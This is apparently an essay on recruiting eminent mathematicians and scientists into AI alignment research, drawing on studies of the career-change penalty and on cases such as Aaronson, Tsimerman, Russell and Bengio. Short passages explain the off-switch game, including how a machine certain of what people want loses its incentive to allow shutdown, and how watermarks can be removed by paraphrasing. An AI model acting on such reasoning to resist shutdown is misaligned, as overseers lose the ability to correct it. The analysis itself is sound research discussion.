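Scientists choose when to move, and some may move because they have run out of good ideas. Hill and colleagues therefore studied retractions, which can push people out of a line of research at a time they did not choose. They identified 18,505 scientists who had cited one of 13,455 retracted papers at least twice but had not written it, and compared them with similar scientists who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. After the retraction, the affected scientists moved further from their earlier work, and the impact of their papers fell.

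This is better evidence of cause than the simple comparison, but a retraction may make readers lose interest in a whole line of research, so later papers could do worse even if their authors stayed in the field. Somebody pushed out of a field may also have less idea which field to move to than somebody drawn to a new one.

The pandemic drew in scientists from other fields, some of them distant, and COVID-19 papers had a median pivot of 0.82. These papers were too new to have many citations, so the researchers judged them by how often their journals had published hits in the past. COVID-19 papers did better than average overall, but papers whose authors had moved further did worse. An important subject can evidently make up for some of the penalty. Alignment might win newcomers readers in the same way, although it is easier to attract readers than to produce correct results.

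### Reputation or knowledge?

A newcomer's papers may be received worse because nobody in the new field knows the person, or because the papers are worse. The 2024 version tested this by comparing papers that the same person published in the same journal in the same year. The penalty was about 28% less steep in this comparison, so losing a familiar audience probably explains some of the penalty but not most of it.

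Patent data also suggest that knowledge matters more than reputation. Inventors' smallest pivots led to hits 8.0% of the time, and their largest 3.8%. Patents with the largest pivots were also worth an estimated 29% less than those with the smallest, based on how the company's share price moved on the day each patent was issued. Investors have little reason to care whether an inventor is well known in a particular discipline.

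Colbourn was right that newcomers bring fresh ideas. Scientists who moved to a distant field tended to cite combinations of journals that other papers rarely cite together. But influential papers usually have mostly conventional combinations and a few unusual ones, and these scientists' papers had too few of the conventional ones. The scientists had new ideas but lacked some of the background knowledge they needed to use them well.

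The penalty was slightly smaller for scientists early in their careers, but still large. Graduate students who enter a new discipline are about 13 percentage points less likely to finish than those who stay in their own, and they don't publish better papers. A funder may still prefer students because they cost less to redirect, but students may also have trouble adapting.

Larger teams, new co-authors and research funding did not remove the penalty either. This is discouraging for a fellowship that mainly offers money and new colleagues. But the study counted anyone the scientist had not published with before as a "new co-author", and that person may have known no more about the subject than the scientist did. Dashun Wang, who helped lead the study, told Physics World that institutions should offer protected time and pair newcomers with established scholars in the new field. This advice is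 sensible, but the study didn't test whether an expert partner would solve the problem.

### Criticism of the study

The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, had an expert evaluate the earlier version. Kao and Reinstein (2025) report in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* that the evaluator praised the data but thought the study might have neglected the benefits of pivoting, and that its results might reflect the timing of rewards or changes in what journals prefer to publish. The evaluator was also concerned that the study measured distance using journals rather than fields.

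Hill and colleagues still find the penalty when they use fields, which is a good answer to the concern about fields. They also found it whether they counted citations after two, five or ten years, so slow recognition could explain it only if recognition took more than a decade. Changing journal preferences are harder to rule out, though they wouldn't easily explain the lower market value of patents.

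The complaint about neglected benefits is the most important for alignment. A hit rate compares a paper with others in its own field and year, so it cannot show whether the scientist should have moved to that field. A mediocre paper on a neglected problem may be worth more than an excellent one on a crowded problem. *Nature*, which published the study, responded with an editorial in favor of scientists exploring new fields, according to Academica's *We must address the "pivot penalty" that affects researchers exploring new fields*. A funder who thinks alignment matters far more than topology can reasonably accept the penalty in exchange for the value of the new work.

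### What Fields medallists do next

Colbourn's simplest rule was to invite every Fields medallist. In *Prizes and Productivity*, Borjas and Doran (2013) studied what medallists do after they win by comparing 47 of them with 43 "contenders", who had won other major prizes and whose early work was also widely cited. Luck often decides who gets the medal, because the organisers award it only every four years and only to people under 40 at the start of that year. One strong candidate, Oded Schramm, missed his last chance because he was born three weeks too early.

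The winners and the contenders both published three or four papers a year until the medal. Afterwards, the winners' output fell by about 24% relative to the contenders'. The winners' papers also got fewer citations, and they took on slightly fewer students.

Borjas and Doran attribute about half of the fall in output to medallists trying new subjects. They sorted papers into 73 fields and counted a paper as unfamiliar if it lay outside a mathematician's two main fields and the fields most closely linked to them by citations. Before the medal, about 5% of papers by both medallists and contenders were unfamiliar. Afterwards, the share rose to 25% for medallists and 10% for contenders. An unfamiliar paper took about 0.2 years longer to prepare than a familiar one. The medal led to roughly 0.6 more unfamiliar papers a year, so the extra preparation took up about 12% of a medallist's time (0.6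 × 0.2).

Medallists were much more willing to try something new than equally gifted mathematicians who had missed the prize. This is encouraging for recruiters, who might expect such successful people to be hard to move. The award itself was only $15,000, so the change presumably came from the prestige and opportunities that followed, which left medallists with less to prove and more freedom to look like beginners. But they chose their new subjects themselves, whereas an alignment funder would be choosing for them.

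The delay also looks manageable. Ten extra weeks per paper nearly doubles the time for someone who writes four papers a year, but it is not long to spend learning a new field. The delay may be longer for scientists who move to alignment, since many of the "unfamiliar" papers were still mathematics.

Three of the medallists later applied mathematics to distant subjects. Stephen Smale, who had solved a famous problem in topology, turned to oscillators such as pendulums and electrical circuits, and his work helped found chaos theory. David Mumford moved from algebraic geometry to the mathematics of vision. René Thom developed catastrophe theory, which describes how gradual causes can produce sudden changes, but critics later attacked many of its applications to biology and social science as empty.

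Borjas and Doran knew of no comparable case among the contenders. Three out of 47 is about 6%, which is low for a funder paying $5 million per person but respectable for achievements of this size. The rate must be higher among medallists who seriously tried to change subject, since many never tried.

### Physicists in molecular biology

Optimists about recruiting outsiders often cite the physicists who helped create molecular biology. Max Delbrück trained as a theoretical physicist and left Germany for the California Institute of Technology in 1937 on a Rockefeller Foundation fellowship. In 1943 he and Salvador Luria showed that bacteria become resistant to viruses through random mutations that happen before they meet the virus. Francis Crick had a physics degree and worked on naval mines during the war. He took up biology at 31 and found the structure of DNA with James Watson six years later.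 Walter Gilbert was teaching physics at Harvard when he became interested in biology, and later shared a Nobel Prize for a method of reading DNA sequences.

Delbrück's case is especially close to the recruitment strategy, because the Rockefeller Foundation was deliberately paying for physicists and chemists to work on biological problems. But the foundation did not have to persuade a celebrated physicist to leave physics. Delbrück was about 30, and Crick had not finished a doctorate. Both also had partners who knew more biology than they did. Erwin Schrödinger, who was one of the world's leading physicists, wrote a short book, *What Is Life?*, that inspired several younger people to change fields, but he did not become a biologist himself.

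These cases show that a move can succeed, but not how often. Ten physicists who became famous biologists could be half of the 20 who tried or 1% of the 1,000 who tried. We would know the same ten names either way, because few people write biographies of physicists who spent five years on genetics and found nothing. To estimate the odds, somebody would have to list everyone who moved, regardless of how their later work turned out, as Borjas and Doran could do with the medallists.

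Famous successes also make scientists' counterfactual contributions look larger than they were. Rosalind Franklin and the chemist Linus Pauling were working on the structure of DNA too, so Crick and Watson probably discovered it only a little sooner than someone else would have. Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes, later became convinced that large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic ran trials and found no benefit. His fame had helped get the idea taken seriously, and Colbourn feared the same would happen with a prizewinner's misguided paper on alignment.

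### When outsiders do well

Outsiders have a better record in small fields that have just lost a leading figure. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, and compared the subfields they had worked in with similar subfields whose leading figures had lived.

After a star scientist died, the star's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Within five years the increase had made up for the loss. The additional papers came mainly from people in other fields, not from the star's old rivals. These papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

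This seems to contradict the pivot penalty because the two studies describe different people. Hill and colleagues averaged over everyone who moved, while Azoulay and colleagues counted those who saw an opening and chose to enter. Scientists in the second study also moved much shorter distances. A typical subfield had fewer than a hundred papers at the time of the death, so an outsider could still be a biomedical scientist with the right training.

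Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a star. The stars did not appear to keep them out by controlling grants or journals. Recruiting a Fields medallist to the tiny theoretical side of alignment could therefore deter people with better ideas if the medallist's approach came to dominate.

### How far this applies to alignment

Alignment has less accumulated knowledge for a newcomer to learn than most of the fields in these studies. The pivot penalty has grown over the past five decades in 88% of scientific fields, which makes sense if newcomers have had more and more to learn. The penalty should be smaller in a young field. But a mathematician who wants to work on current AI systems also has to learn machine learning, which is now a large subject.

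The closest comparison comes from machine learning itself. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet did so well at recognising images that much of the field switched from older statistical methods to deep learning. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025) followed more than 5,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences in the preceding decade. Those who stuck to their old topics wrote more papers, but after 2012 their work had less impact. Impact per author kept rising the further researchers moved from their earlier work. Previously successful researchers were slower to change.

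So expertise can lose its value quickly when a field changes abruptly, and alignment research may change this way as AI does. That would narrow the gap between specialists and newcomers. The study is a weaker argument for hiring a topologist, because everyone in it already worked in machine learning. It also suggests that eminent people may be slow to abandon an approach that has stopped working, at least in the field where they became eminent.

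All these studies rely heavily on citations, which are probably a worse guide to the value of research in alignment than in most fields. A newcomer who shows that a popular approach is hopeless might do more good than the specialists who keep citing one another's work on it. But the patent results suggest that newcomers' difficulties are not limited to getting cited. If mistakes are harder to detect in alignment than elsewhere, newcomers may also take longer to learn from theirs.

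Funders can reduce the penalty by choosing people whose knowledge is already relevant, such as statisticians or theoretical computer scientists. Fitting the problem to a recruit's existing methods should make the move more likely to succeed, as well as cheaper for funders.

A recruit who stays in alignment may overcome the penalty altogether. Hill and colleagues' main measure looks back only three years, so a mathematician's first alignment paper would count as an enormous pivot, but a paper written after three years of only alignment work would count as a small one. Wang describes changes of direction as costly "at least initially". Colbourn's short contracts would therefore pay for the period when a recruit was likely to be least productive.

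## What happened when eminent researchers were brought into AI safety

Scott Aaronson's time at OpenAI is the closest thing to a trial of Colbourn's fellowship. Aaronson was a well-known professor in a distant subject, kept his university post, and had considerable freedom to choose what he worked on. He stayed for two years, long enough to get past some of the initial difficulty of changing fields.

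### Scott Aaronson

Aaronson teaches at the University of Texas at Austin and works on complexity theory, the mathematics of how much computation a problem requires, especially on quantum computers. For many years he had known people who worried about AI, but he had not joined them. In 2022 a reader of his blog asked what it would take to get him to work on alignment instead. The obstacle was that nobody had brought him a well-defined problem. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, saw the exchange and got in touch.

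In June 2022 Aaronson announced that he would spend a year on leave at OpenAI, thinking about the theoretical foundations of AI safety. He could do most of the work from Austin and keep running his quantum computing centre. His pay is not public, so we don't know whether it was close to the $500,000 he had reportedly mentioned.

He explained his decision in a lecture at the University of Texas that November. He said that a science needs either experiments or a mathematical theory so that researchers can find out when they are wrong. Alignment had long had neither, but language models had now made experiments possible. His account of himself was much like what Yudkowsky had said about legible geniuses, that they do well where they get feedback.

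His best-known project at OpenAI was a way of marking text so that its owner could later prove that a model wrote it. A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability p, then picking one at random. In Aaronson's scheme, a secret key and the last few tokens together determine a number r between 0 and 1 for each candidate, and the model picks the candidate with the largest value of

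r^(1/p)

To anyone without the key, the r values look random and each token still comes up with probability p, so the text reads as well as before. Someone with the key can recompute r for every token in a document and add up −ln(1 − r). Unmarked text averages 1 per token. Marked text averages 1.5 if the model was choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. A marked passage of 200 such tokens would score about 300 instead of 200, and an unmarked passage of that length would score that high less than once in a billion times.

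The watermark disappears when the model has no real choice of words, as in completing a famous quotation, and anyone can remove it by having a different model paraphrase the text. Aaronson acknowledged the second weakness from the start.

An OpenAI engineer built a working prototype of Aaronson's watermark, but the company did not release it. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that nearly a third of ChatGPT users in a company survey said such a feature would put them off. Google DeepMind added its own watermark to its Gemini models that year. Researchers at the University of Maryland had published a different method in January 2023, about two months after Aaronson's lecture. Without him, watermarking would probably have been developed within months anyway, although his idea is elegant and others have built on it.

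Watermarking also isn't alignment research in the usual sense. It helps a teacher spot a machine-written essay, or a platform trace propaganda, but it doesn't make a model pursue what its developers intend. Aaronson recalls, at his own expense, that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, would ask him for the mathematical definition of an AI loving humanity, and he would reply that he was still thinking about that but had made some progress on watermarking.

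A theorist given two years to work on a very vague problem will understandably look for a part of it that can be stated precisely and has a checkable answer. Colbourn's fellows would have had less time and been tempted to do the same.

The leave did have one lasting effect. Aaronson returned to Texas in 2024 and built a group there that applies theoretical computer science to alignment, with a three-year grant from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Most scientists in the British grant study drifted back towards their old subject when the money ended. Aaronson also went back to quantum computing, but he still does some work on alignment and is training students in it. Those students may contribute more than he did at OpenAI.

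### Jacob Tsimerman

In July 2026 OpenAI recruited a Fields medallist, the kind of researcher Colbourn had wanted. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto won the medal after helping to prove the André–Oort conjecture, which connects arithmetic with geometry. Cohen (2026), in *The Math Superstar Who’s Terrified of AI*, reports that when the winners were asked about their plans, Tsimerman said he was starting a job at OpenAI, where he would work on safety.

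News reports differ on whether Jacob Tsimerman left the University of Toronto permanently. Nichols (2026), in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*, reports that he is leaving the university, but Cohen calls it a leave, and the podcast TOE (2026) describes his departure from academia as temporary. A leave seems more likely. Aaronson took a leave, and Colbourn recommended one. Tsimerman's salary is not public.

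Tsimerman already thought the problem was serious. In 2025 he and Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, which classifies the ways AI might lead to the death of all or nearly all people. Some scenarios involve people using AI destructively, and others involve AI escaping human control. The paper is closer to risk analysis than to mathematics, so it is better evidence of his motives than of whether his mathematical ability transfers to alignment research.

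He told the Toronto Star that he made the move because he considers AI safety the most important question of our time and thought a machine-learning lab was the best place to work on it, Nichols reports.

Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) adds a third: he expected AI to be better at mathematics than mathematicians within two years. He had already stopped taking graduate students because he feared preparing them for careers that might not exist. He loves being the first to solve hard problems, and a machine that always solved them before he did would spoil that.

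Myers's results on biomedical grants suggest that scientists demand a lot of money to leave a subject they know. But the amount depends on what they think they are giving up, so mathematicians who expect their subject to offer little in two years' time should be easier to recruit. Leaving was evidently still hard for Tsimerman, who told TOE that he was grieving over the change.

His earlier career also suggests that prestige influences him more than pay. As a graduate student he spent two months as an intern at Jane Street, a trading firm that hires mathematicians, and worked part-time for another investment firm. He liked the problems and the colleagues but preferred the freedom of research. Two years before he won the medal, which comes with $15,000 and enormous prestige, he gave up what he called "fun side projects" for work that he thought would impress the committee. This is only one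 case, but it favours the part of Colbourn's plan that relied on a prestigious invitation over the part that relied on money.

Critics thought the move wasteful. Luca Ambrogioni, a professor of machine learning, compared it to hiring the footballer Lionel Messi as a project manager, and the German magazine Spektrum reported harsh criticism. The comparison assumes that Tsimerman's talent is specific to mathematics, as Messi's is to football. Peter Sarnak, who supervised his doctorate, told Quanta Magazine that Tsimerman "can learn anything". Tsimerman likes to master a tool in one area and apply it in another where nobody has used it, as he did when he took techniques from the André–Oort problem into a different part of geometry. That makes him better qualified to change fields than most medallists, although his earlier moves were all within mathematics.

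In September, less than two months after the medal, he announced that he was co-founding the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) as its scientific director. Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* describes an independent body in the San Francisco Bay Area, run much like a university mathematics department, with seminars, guest lectures and working groups. Its first full semester begins in January 2027. It is unclear how much time this leaves him for OpenAI. He had earlier called a company's lab the best place for the work, so he may have changed his mind, or he may have wanted to do both.

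MAISI plans to teach newcomers the existing theory and, when necessary, to publish through lecture notes and blogs without peer review. Tsimerman says he would be thrilled if somebody else solved the problem first. His hurry makes sense given his forecast, but outside checks are already scarce in alignment, and readers may be less skeptical of a medallist's lecture notes. Proofs are easier to check than most alignment work, but it is harder to check whether a proof's assumptions describe a real AI system, and a seminar of mathematicians could easily miss a mismatch.

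Otherwise, Tsimerman's visible output since the medal consists of interviews and a November essay in Time, in which he argued for a mathematical theory of how AI systems work. Four months is too short a time to expect research results. He hopes to prove that groups of AI agents will not act in unintended ways, and he told Quanta Magazine that the stakes call for "a very high level of assurance". Such a proof would be alignment research in the full sense, unlike watermarking. Sutskever set Aaronson a similar goal, and Aaronson made little progress on it.

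Researchers from cryptography and other fields have set up a similar body, RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence. Its founders argue that testing can find failures but cannot establish that a whole class of failures is absent. They point to cryptography, where researchers defined vague ideas such as secrecy exactly, then built systems that met the definitions. They also want to study whether guarantees still hold when people combine safe parts into a larger system. Cryptographers are used to assuming an intelligent opponent, so their habits are closer to what alignment needs than a number theorist's are. But they had something definite to protect, such as a message, and nobody has an equally definite statement of what people want from an AI.

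### The professors who said no

MIRI was trying to interest mathematicians long before OpenAI existed. Yudkowsky said MIRI had found that money does not get professors to work on problems that bore them. He gave no names, sums or numbers, so we can't tell whether MIRI made thirty serious offers or had a few discouraging conversations.

MIRI's workshops are better documented. From about 2012 it paid for mathematicians and computer scientists to spend several days on its problems, a small-scale version of Colbourn's retreat. The mathematical physicist John Baez came to one in 2013 and wrote about it with interest on his blog, but he didn't change fields. Those who joined were mostly young. Scott Garrabrant and Critch both came from mathematics PhDs, and Critch later wrote the taxonomy with Tsimerman.

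Their best-known result is *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant, Critch and three colleagues, on how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. They imagined a market in which traders bet on such statements, and built a procedure for setting the prices so that no trader with limited computing power could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Other good properties follow from this, such as that the probabilities come to reflect patterns among theorems before anyone has found the proofs.

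Theorists admired the paper, but developers have had little use for it so far. MIRI announced in 2020 that its main research effort of the preceding years had not worked out, and in 2024 it turned mostly to warning governments and the public. Yudkowsky took the professors' refusals as evidence about what money can do, but they may also have been a reasonable judgement of the problems on offer, since a professor who gave up a good research programme for MIRI's in 2014 would have joined one that its own leaders later abandoned.

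Aaronson had declined to work on AI safety for years, then agreed within months once he could see a way to make progress. MIRI's experience is therefore a poor guide to how professors would respond now that they can study real systems.

### Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio

Some of the most eminent people in AI safety entered the field without being offered anything to do so. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, began warning in public around 2013 that researchers had given little thought to what would happen if they succeeded. In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and Open Philanthropy gave it about $5.5 million. That is roughly what Colbourn would have paid one fellow for a year, but Russell had already decided what he wanted to do before the centre received the money.

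In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Russell's group analysed his proposal for an AI that is uncertain what people want. Their machine can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. Suppose the machine estimates that an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it acts, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it leaves the decision to a person who knows which is true, the person will allow the action only when it is good. The expected value is then 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the machine does best by letting the person decide whether to switch it off.

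The incentive weakens if the person makes mistakes, and disappears if the machine becomes certain of what the person wants. Yudkowsky's objection concerns the second case. Once a machine has learned everything it can, it no longer gains by asking, and if its way of learning was slightly wrong, it will be confident but mistaken about what the person wants. Russell's idea helps most while the machine still has a lot to learn. No company has built a leading model around the idea.

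His students may matter more than the theorem. Rohin Shah, who did his doctorate at the centre, went on to lead safety research at Google DeepMind, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who was first author on the off-switch paper, now runs a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Neither had to be recruited away from an established career. A senior researcher with a well-funded centre can bring in such people for years, unlike a visiting fellow without students.

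Yoshua Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, shared the 2018 Turing Award (computing's highest honour) for his work on neural networks. He had heard the arguments about dangerous AI for years, from Russell's writing and from students, and says he did not take them seriously enough. The release of ChatGPT changed his mind. By mid-2023 he was warning that AI could cause human extinction and had begun to redirect his research. He has said he was thinking of his children and grandchild.

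He chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, for which about a hundred experts reviewed the evidence for governments. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit with around $30 million in donations, to develop what he calls a "Scientist AI". It would explain the world and estimate probabilities without having goals of its own, and could judge whether another AI's proposed action was too dangerous. It is unclear whether a system that can predict what a plan will do differs much from one that can carry out plans, particularly if people are free to act on all its answers.

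Neither Russell nor Bengio had to learn machine learning first, so they probably faced a smaller pivot penalty than a topologist would. But eminent AI researchers who turn to safety don't always do technical work. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, left Google in 2023 at 75 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He has said he is too old for the technical side, and has mainly used his fame to warn people. He would therefore have satisfied a funder who wanted politicians to listen, but not one who wanted alignment research.

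Bengio's October 2026 essay, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, contradicts Tsimerman's statement in July that labs were the best place to work. Staff at a company can study its newest models before anyone else and can sometimes stop a bad decision. But their employer decides what happens to the results, as it did with Aaronson's watermark, and their reputation may make the company look safer than it is. For a funder, the choice depends on what the recruit would work on. Tsimerman could prove a theorem about AI agents in Berkeley without access to a company's models, but someone studying why an unreleased model behaves badly needs access to that model.

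### Sixty grants instead of one fellow

Britain's AI Security Institute has tried to draw researchers into alignment work while most of them stay at their current institutions. Its Alignment Project, launched in July 2025 with support from governments, companies and charities, offers research grants and computing. It received over 800 applications from 466 institutions and funded 60 projects in the first round, or about one in thirteen. The fund has £27 million available, but a later round will share it, so the first 60 projects should average less than £450,000 each. At recent exchange rates, the whole fund would pay for about seven of Colbourn's fellows for a year.

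The institute asked for help from particular disciplines, including complexity theory, cryptography, economics and cognitive science, and described problems in terms each would recognise. Myers's results would support this approach. One outcome is Silverstein and Ganguli's physics project.

The 800 applications are the best evidence so far that interest in alignment reaches well beyond the organisations already working on it, since the forum's count was only about 600 people in technical AI safety worldwide. But applying for a grant is a much smaller commitment than changing fields. Some of the applications must have come from people already in the field, and others from researchers who described their existing work as alignment. A grant can let such researchers keep their subject without saying so, whereas Huawei's mathematicians kept theirs openly.

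Most of the projects have been running for less than a year, so it is too early to judge the programme by its published papers. When the grants end, the institute will have a better test. It can count how many of its newcomers still work on alignment without its money, and compare them with applicants who narrowly missed a grant. Few recruiters have such a good comparison group. The institute had at least 740 unsuccessful applications, so it could easily find people who were nearly as strong.

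### The medallists and the AI companies

On 11 September 2026, just as Tsimerman was launching his institute, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration against the way AI companies were treating mathematics. Three days earlier, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium problems. The declaration's main complaint is that companies use famous problems to show off their models, whereas mathematicians solve problems to understand something. Its signatories feared that a flood of machine-made proofs could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. They also objected to rushed announcements and poor attribution of other people's work.

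The signatories included Terence Tao, Peter Scholze and Maxim Kontsevich, all of whom LessWrong users had wanted to recruit. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) explains that the text grew out of a week of discussion and regrets that there was no time to consult more people. Tao had been the best-known optimist about AI in mathematics and had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI. In *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, Howlett (2026) reports that by September Tao was calling the video "that infamous advertisement" and writing that companies were racing to build powerful autonomous AI regardless of its value to society.

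The word "misalignment" in the title refers to the companies' aims, not their models' behaviour, so signing the declaration did not commit anyone to the view that AI might kill people. But the declaration describes the trouble in mathematics as part of "broader alignment issues" affecting other professions and society. A funder might find these mathematicians more willing to listen than they were in 2022. They might also be less willing to work for an AI company, which would make it easier for independent bodies such as MAISI or a government institute to compete for them.

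More than 7,000 people signed within a week. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains two critical replies. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that standards of proof and understanding have always changed and that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher, agrees that understanding is what counts, but finds it strange for mathematicians to spend decades rewarding people for output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. Doğan's point also applies to recruitment, because young mathematicians get jobs by publishing, and moving to alignment work would mean they stop publishing in the journals that hiring committees read.

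In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Timothy Gowers (2026) agrees that mathematics is in crisis but objects to the suggestion that understanding is the proper goal and problem-solving only a tool. Some mathematicians seek understanding in order to solve problems while others solve problems in order to understand, and Gowers thinks both temperaments have been good for the subject. He says his own is close to that of Tsimerman, who also did not sign. He also says that OpenAI has given him early and free access to its models but has never paid him.

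The disagreement matters for who might be willing to move into AI safety. If AI takes over problem-solving, people of Tsimerman's temperament lose what they most enjoyed, while those who care mainly about understanding may have more to understand. Gowers describes a milder loss. His group at Cambridge had been trying to get computers to prove theorems by studying how people do it. Language models then managed it without that insight, which removed one of the group's main motives, though he still finds the question of how people prove theorems interesting. So a funder who waits for AI to drive great mathematicians out of the field may end up with the problem-solvers and miss the theory-builders, who could be the people to find a framework for alignment.

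Mathematicians who leave academia for AI can also choose work other than safety. Ken Ono, a number theorist at the University of Virginia, had doubted that AI would do serious mathematics. In 2025 he helped write difficult problems to test the newest models, and their answers startled him. Later that year he joined Axiom, a start-up run by his former student Carina Hong that builds AI to discover and prove theorems. The move gave him a new career without requiring him to give up mathematics. His job is capabilities research, though machine-checked proofs might one day help make software safer.

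For a mathematician shaken by what AI can do, a company like Axiom is the natural alternative to an alignment group, and joining one is a much smaller change from their current work. When alignment funders impress people with the power of AI, some may conclude, as Ono did, that the exciting thing is to help build it.

### The missing refusals

These people are all known either because they said yes or because someone publicly named them as possible recruits. Of the roughly 50 living Fields medallists, only Tsimerman is known to have taken a job in AI safety. One in 50 is not an acceptance rate, because as far as anyone knows, most of the others have never had an offer. The acceptance rate among people who received a serious offer could be close to zero or well over half.

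These cases rule out the claim that researchers this eminent will never work on AI safety. They also suggest that very large payments matter less than Colbourn thought. Russell and Bengio took up AI safety without being recruited. Tsimerman had been writing about catastrophe for a year before he joined OpenAI, and Aaronson had been discussing alignment with his readers when Leike emailed him. That email was the cheapest step in any of these cases, and the only one that clearly brought in someone who would otherwise have stayed away.

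Five or six people are too few to show whether eminent recruits do better alignment research than ordinary ones. Only Aaronson has completed a stay at a company, and his best-known result there was on a problem adjacent to alignment. Russell's ideas have influenced how people think about alignment more than how companies train models. Bengio and Tsimerman are both still at an early stage. The strategy has been tried too little to call it a failure, but its supporters can't yet point to a breakthrough.

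Colbourn's two-week retreat would at least show how willing eminent people are to come. Suppose a respected institution invited 20 leading mathematicians and recorded every answer. If one in ten such people would accept, there is an 88% chance that at least one would say yes. If all 20 refused, the true acceptance rate would probably be below 14%.

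## What the bidding for AI researchers since 2025 did to the cost of hiring

When Colbourn proposed paying $5 million for a year's work on alignment in 2023, hardly any researcher earned that much. In 2025, Meta was reportedly offering a few AI researchers more than ten times as much to work on capabilities. Many of the people it wanted could also have done alignment research, so its offers made them more expensive for other employers to hire.

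### Meta's recruitment drive

Meta had fallen behind its rivals and lost many of its researchers. Jackson (2025) reported in *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta* that by August 2025 only three of the 14 researchers credited on a 2023 paper about Llama, Meta's main language model, still worked there. In June 2025, Meta paid billions of dollars for 49% of the data company Scale AI. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to lead a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Fortune (2025) named four researchers who left OpenAI for the new division that month.

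People disagree about what Meta offered. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed that Meta had offered his staff $100 million packages and that nobody important had accepted. Fortune (2025) reported that departures began within days. Altman had an obvious interest in making a rival look desperate. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, implied at a staff meeting that only a few very senior people might have had offers of that size. He said the money was not a sign-on bonus but "all these different things", according to *Meta is offering multi-million pay for AI researchers*. When Wired reported packages of up to $300 million over four years, a Meta spokesman called this false (*Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*).

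Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had left his degree to work on AI, turned down a $125 million offer, according to Asianet Newsable. Mark Zuckerberg then met him and doubled the offer. Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) repeats the New York Times' figure of $250 million over four years, with up to $100 million in the first year.

The often-repeated figure of $1.5 billion comes from Meta's offer to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. 凤凰网科技's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that this was the most the package could have been worth, if he had earned the top bonuses and Meta's shares had done extremely well. He refused the offer, then joined Meta a few months later on undisclosed terms.

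Andrew Tulloch left Meta in September 2026, after about a year. He had waited until Meta launched Muse, its new family of models and assistant, according to *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026). At least eight people left the division in its first two months, though most were Meta veterans rather than new hires, according to TipRanks, citing Business Insider. Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, according to one count cited in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁明亮Seerning, 2026).

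By late 2026, Meta had caught up with much of the field but had not taken the lead. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reports that Wang's group had released several models in recent months, and 凤凰网科技 calls them competitive. Meta had spent enormous sums on chips as well as recruits, so outsiders can't tell how much of its recovery came from the hiring.

### What researchers earn in 2026

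A headline figure such as $250 million usually includes shares that vest over several years, so employees get them only if they stay. Company accounts are a better guide to what AI companies pay. Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on its staff in the third quarter of 2026, or $106,920 per employee per month, according to *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026). That is almost $1.3 million a year. This average covers all employees, and a few very large packages may raise it.

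OpenAI paid its 110 London employees an average of £2.3 million each (about $3.1 million) in 2025, twice the previous year's figure. About a third of that was wages, and the rest was shares. IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), which draws on the Guardian, also reports that the highest packages go to AI researchers.

Advertised salaries for alignment work look modest by comparison because they leave out company shares. In 2026 OpenAI offered an alignment researcher $295,000 to $500,000. Anthropic's advertisement *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) offers $350,000 to $500,000, and the equivalent London post pays £250,000 to £270,000. An older Anthropic advertisement offered $315,000 to $340,000, so base salaries have risen much less than total pay.

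METR's top salary of $503,000 therefore matches what the companies advertise. But METR is a non-profit and has no shares to offer, so its best-paid staff get about 40% of the average package at Anthropic. Most other employers outside the companies pay far less. Britain's AI Security Institute advertised research posts in 2025 at £65,000 to £145,000. A full professor at an American research university earns roughly $175,000, although famous ones can earn several times that.

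Some of the figures in circulation are unconfirmed, such as an investor's claim on a podcast in November 2026 that a new computer science graduate had been offered $40 million in shares over four years. 新智元's *Anthropic开出2.7亿天价疯抢CS本科生！OpenAI迎史上最惨一周* (2026) put the claim in its headline, naming Anthropic as the bidder.

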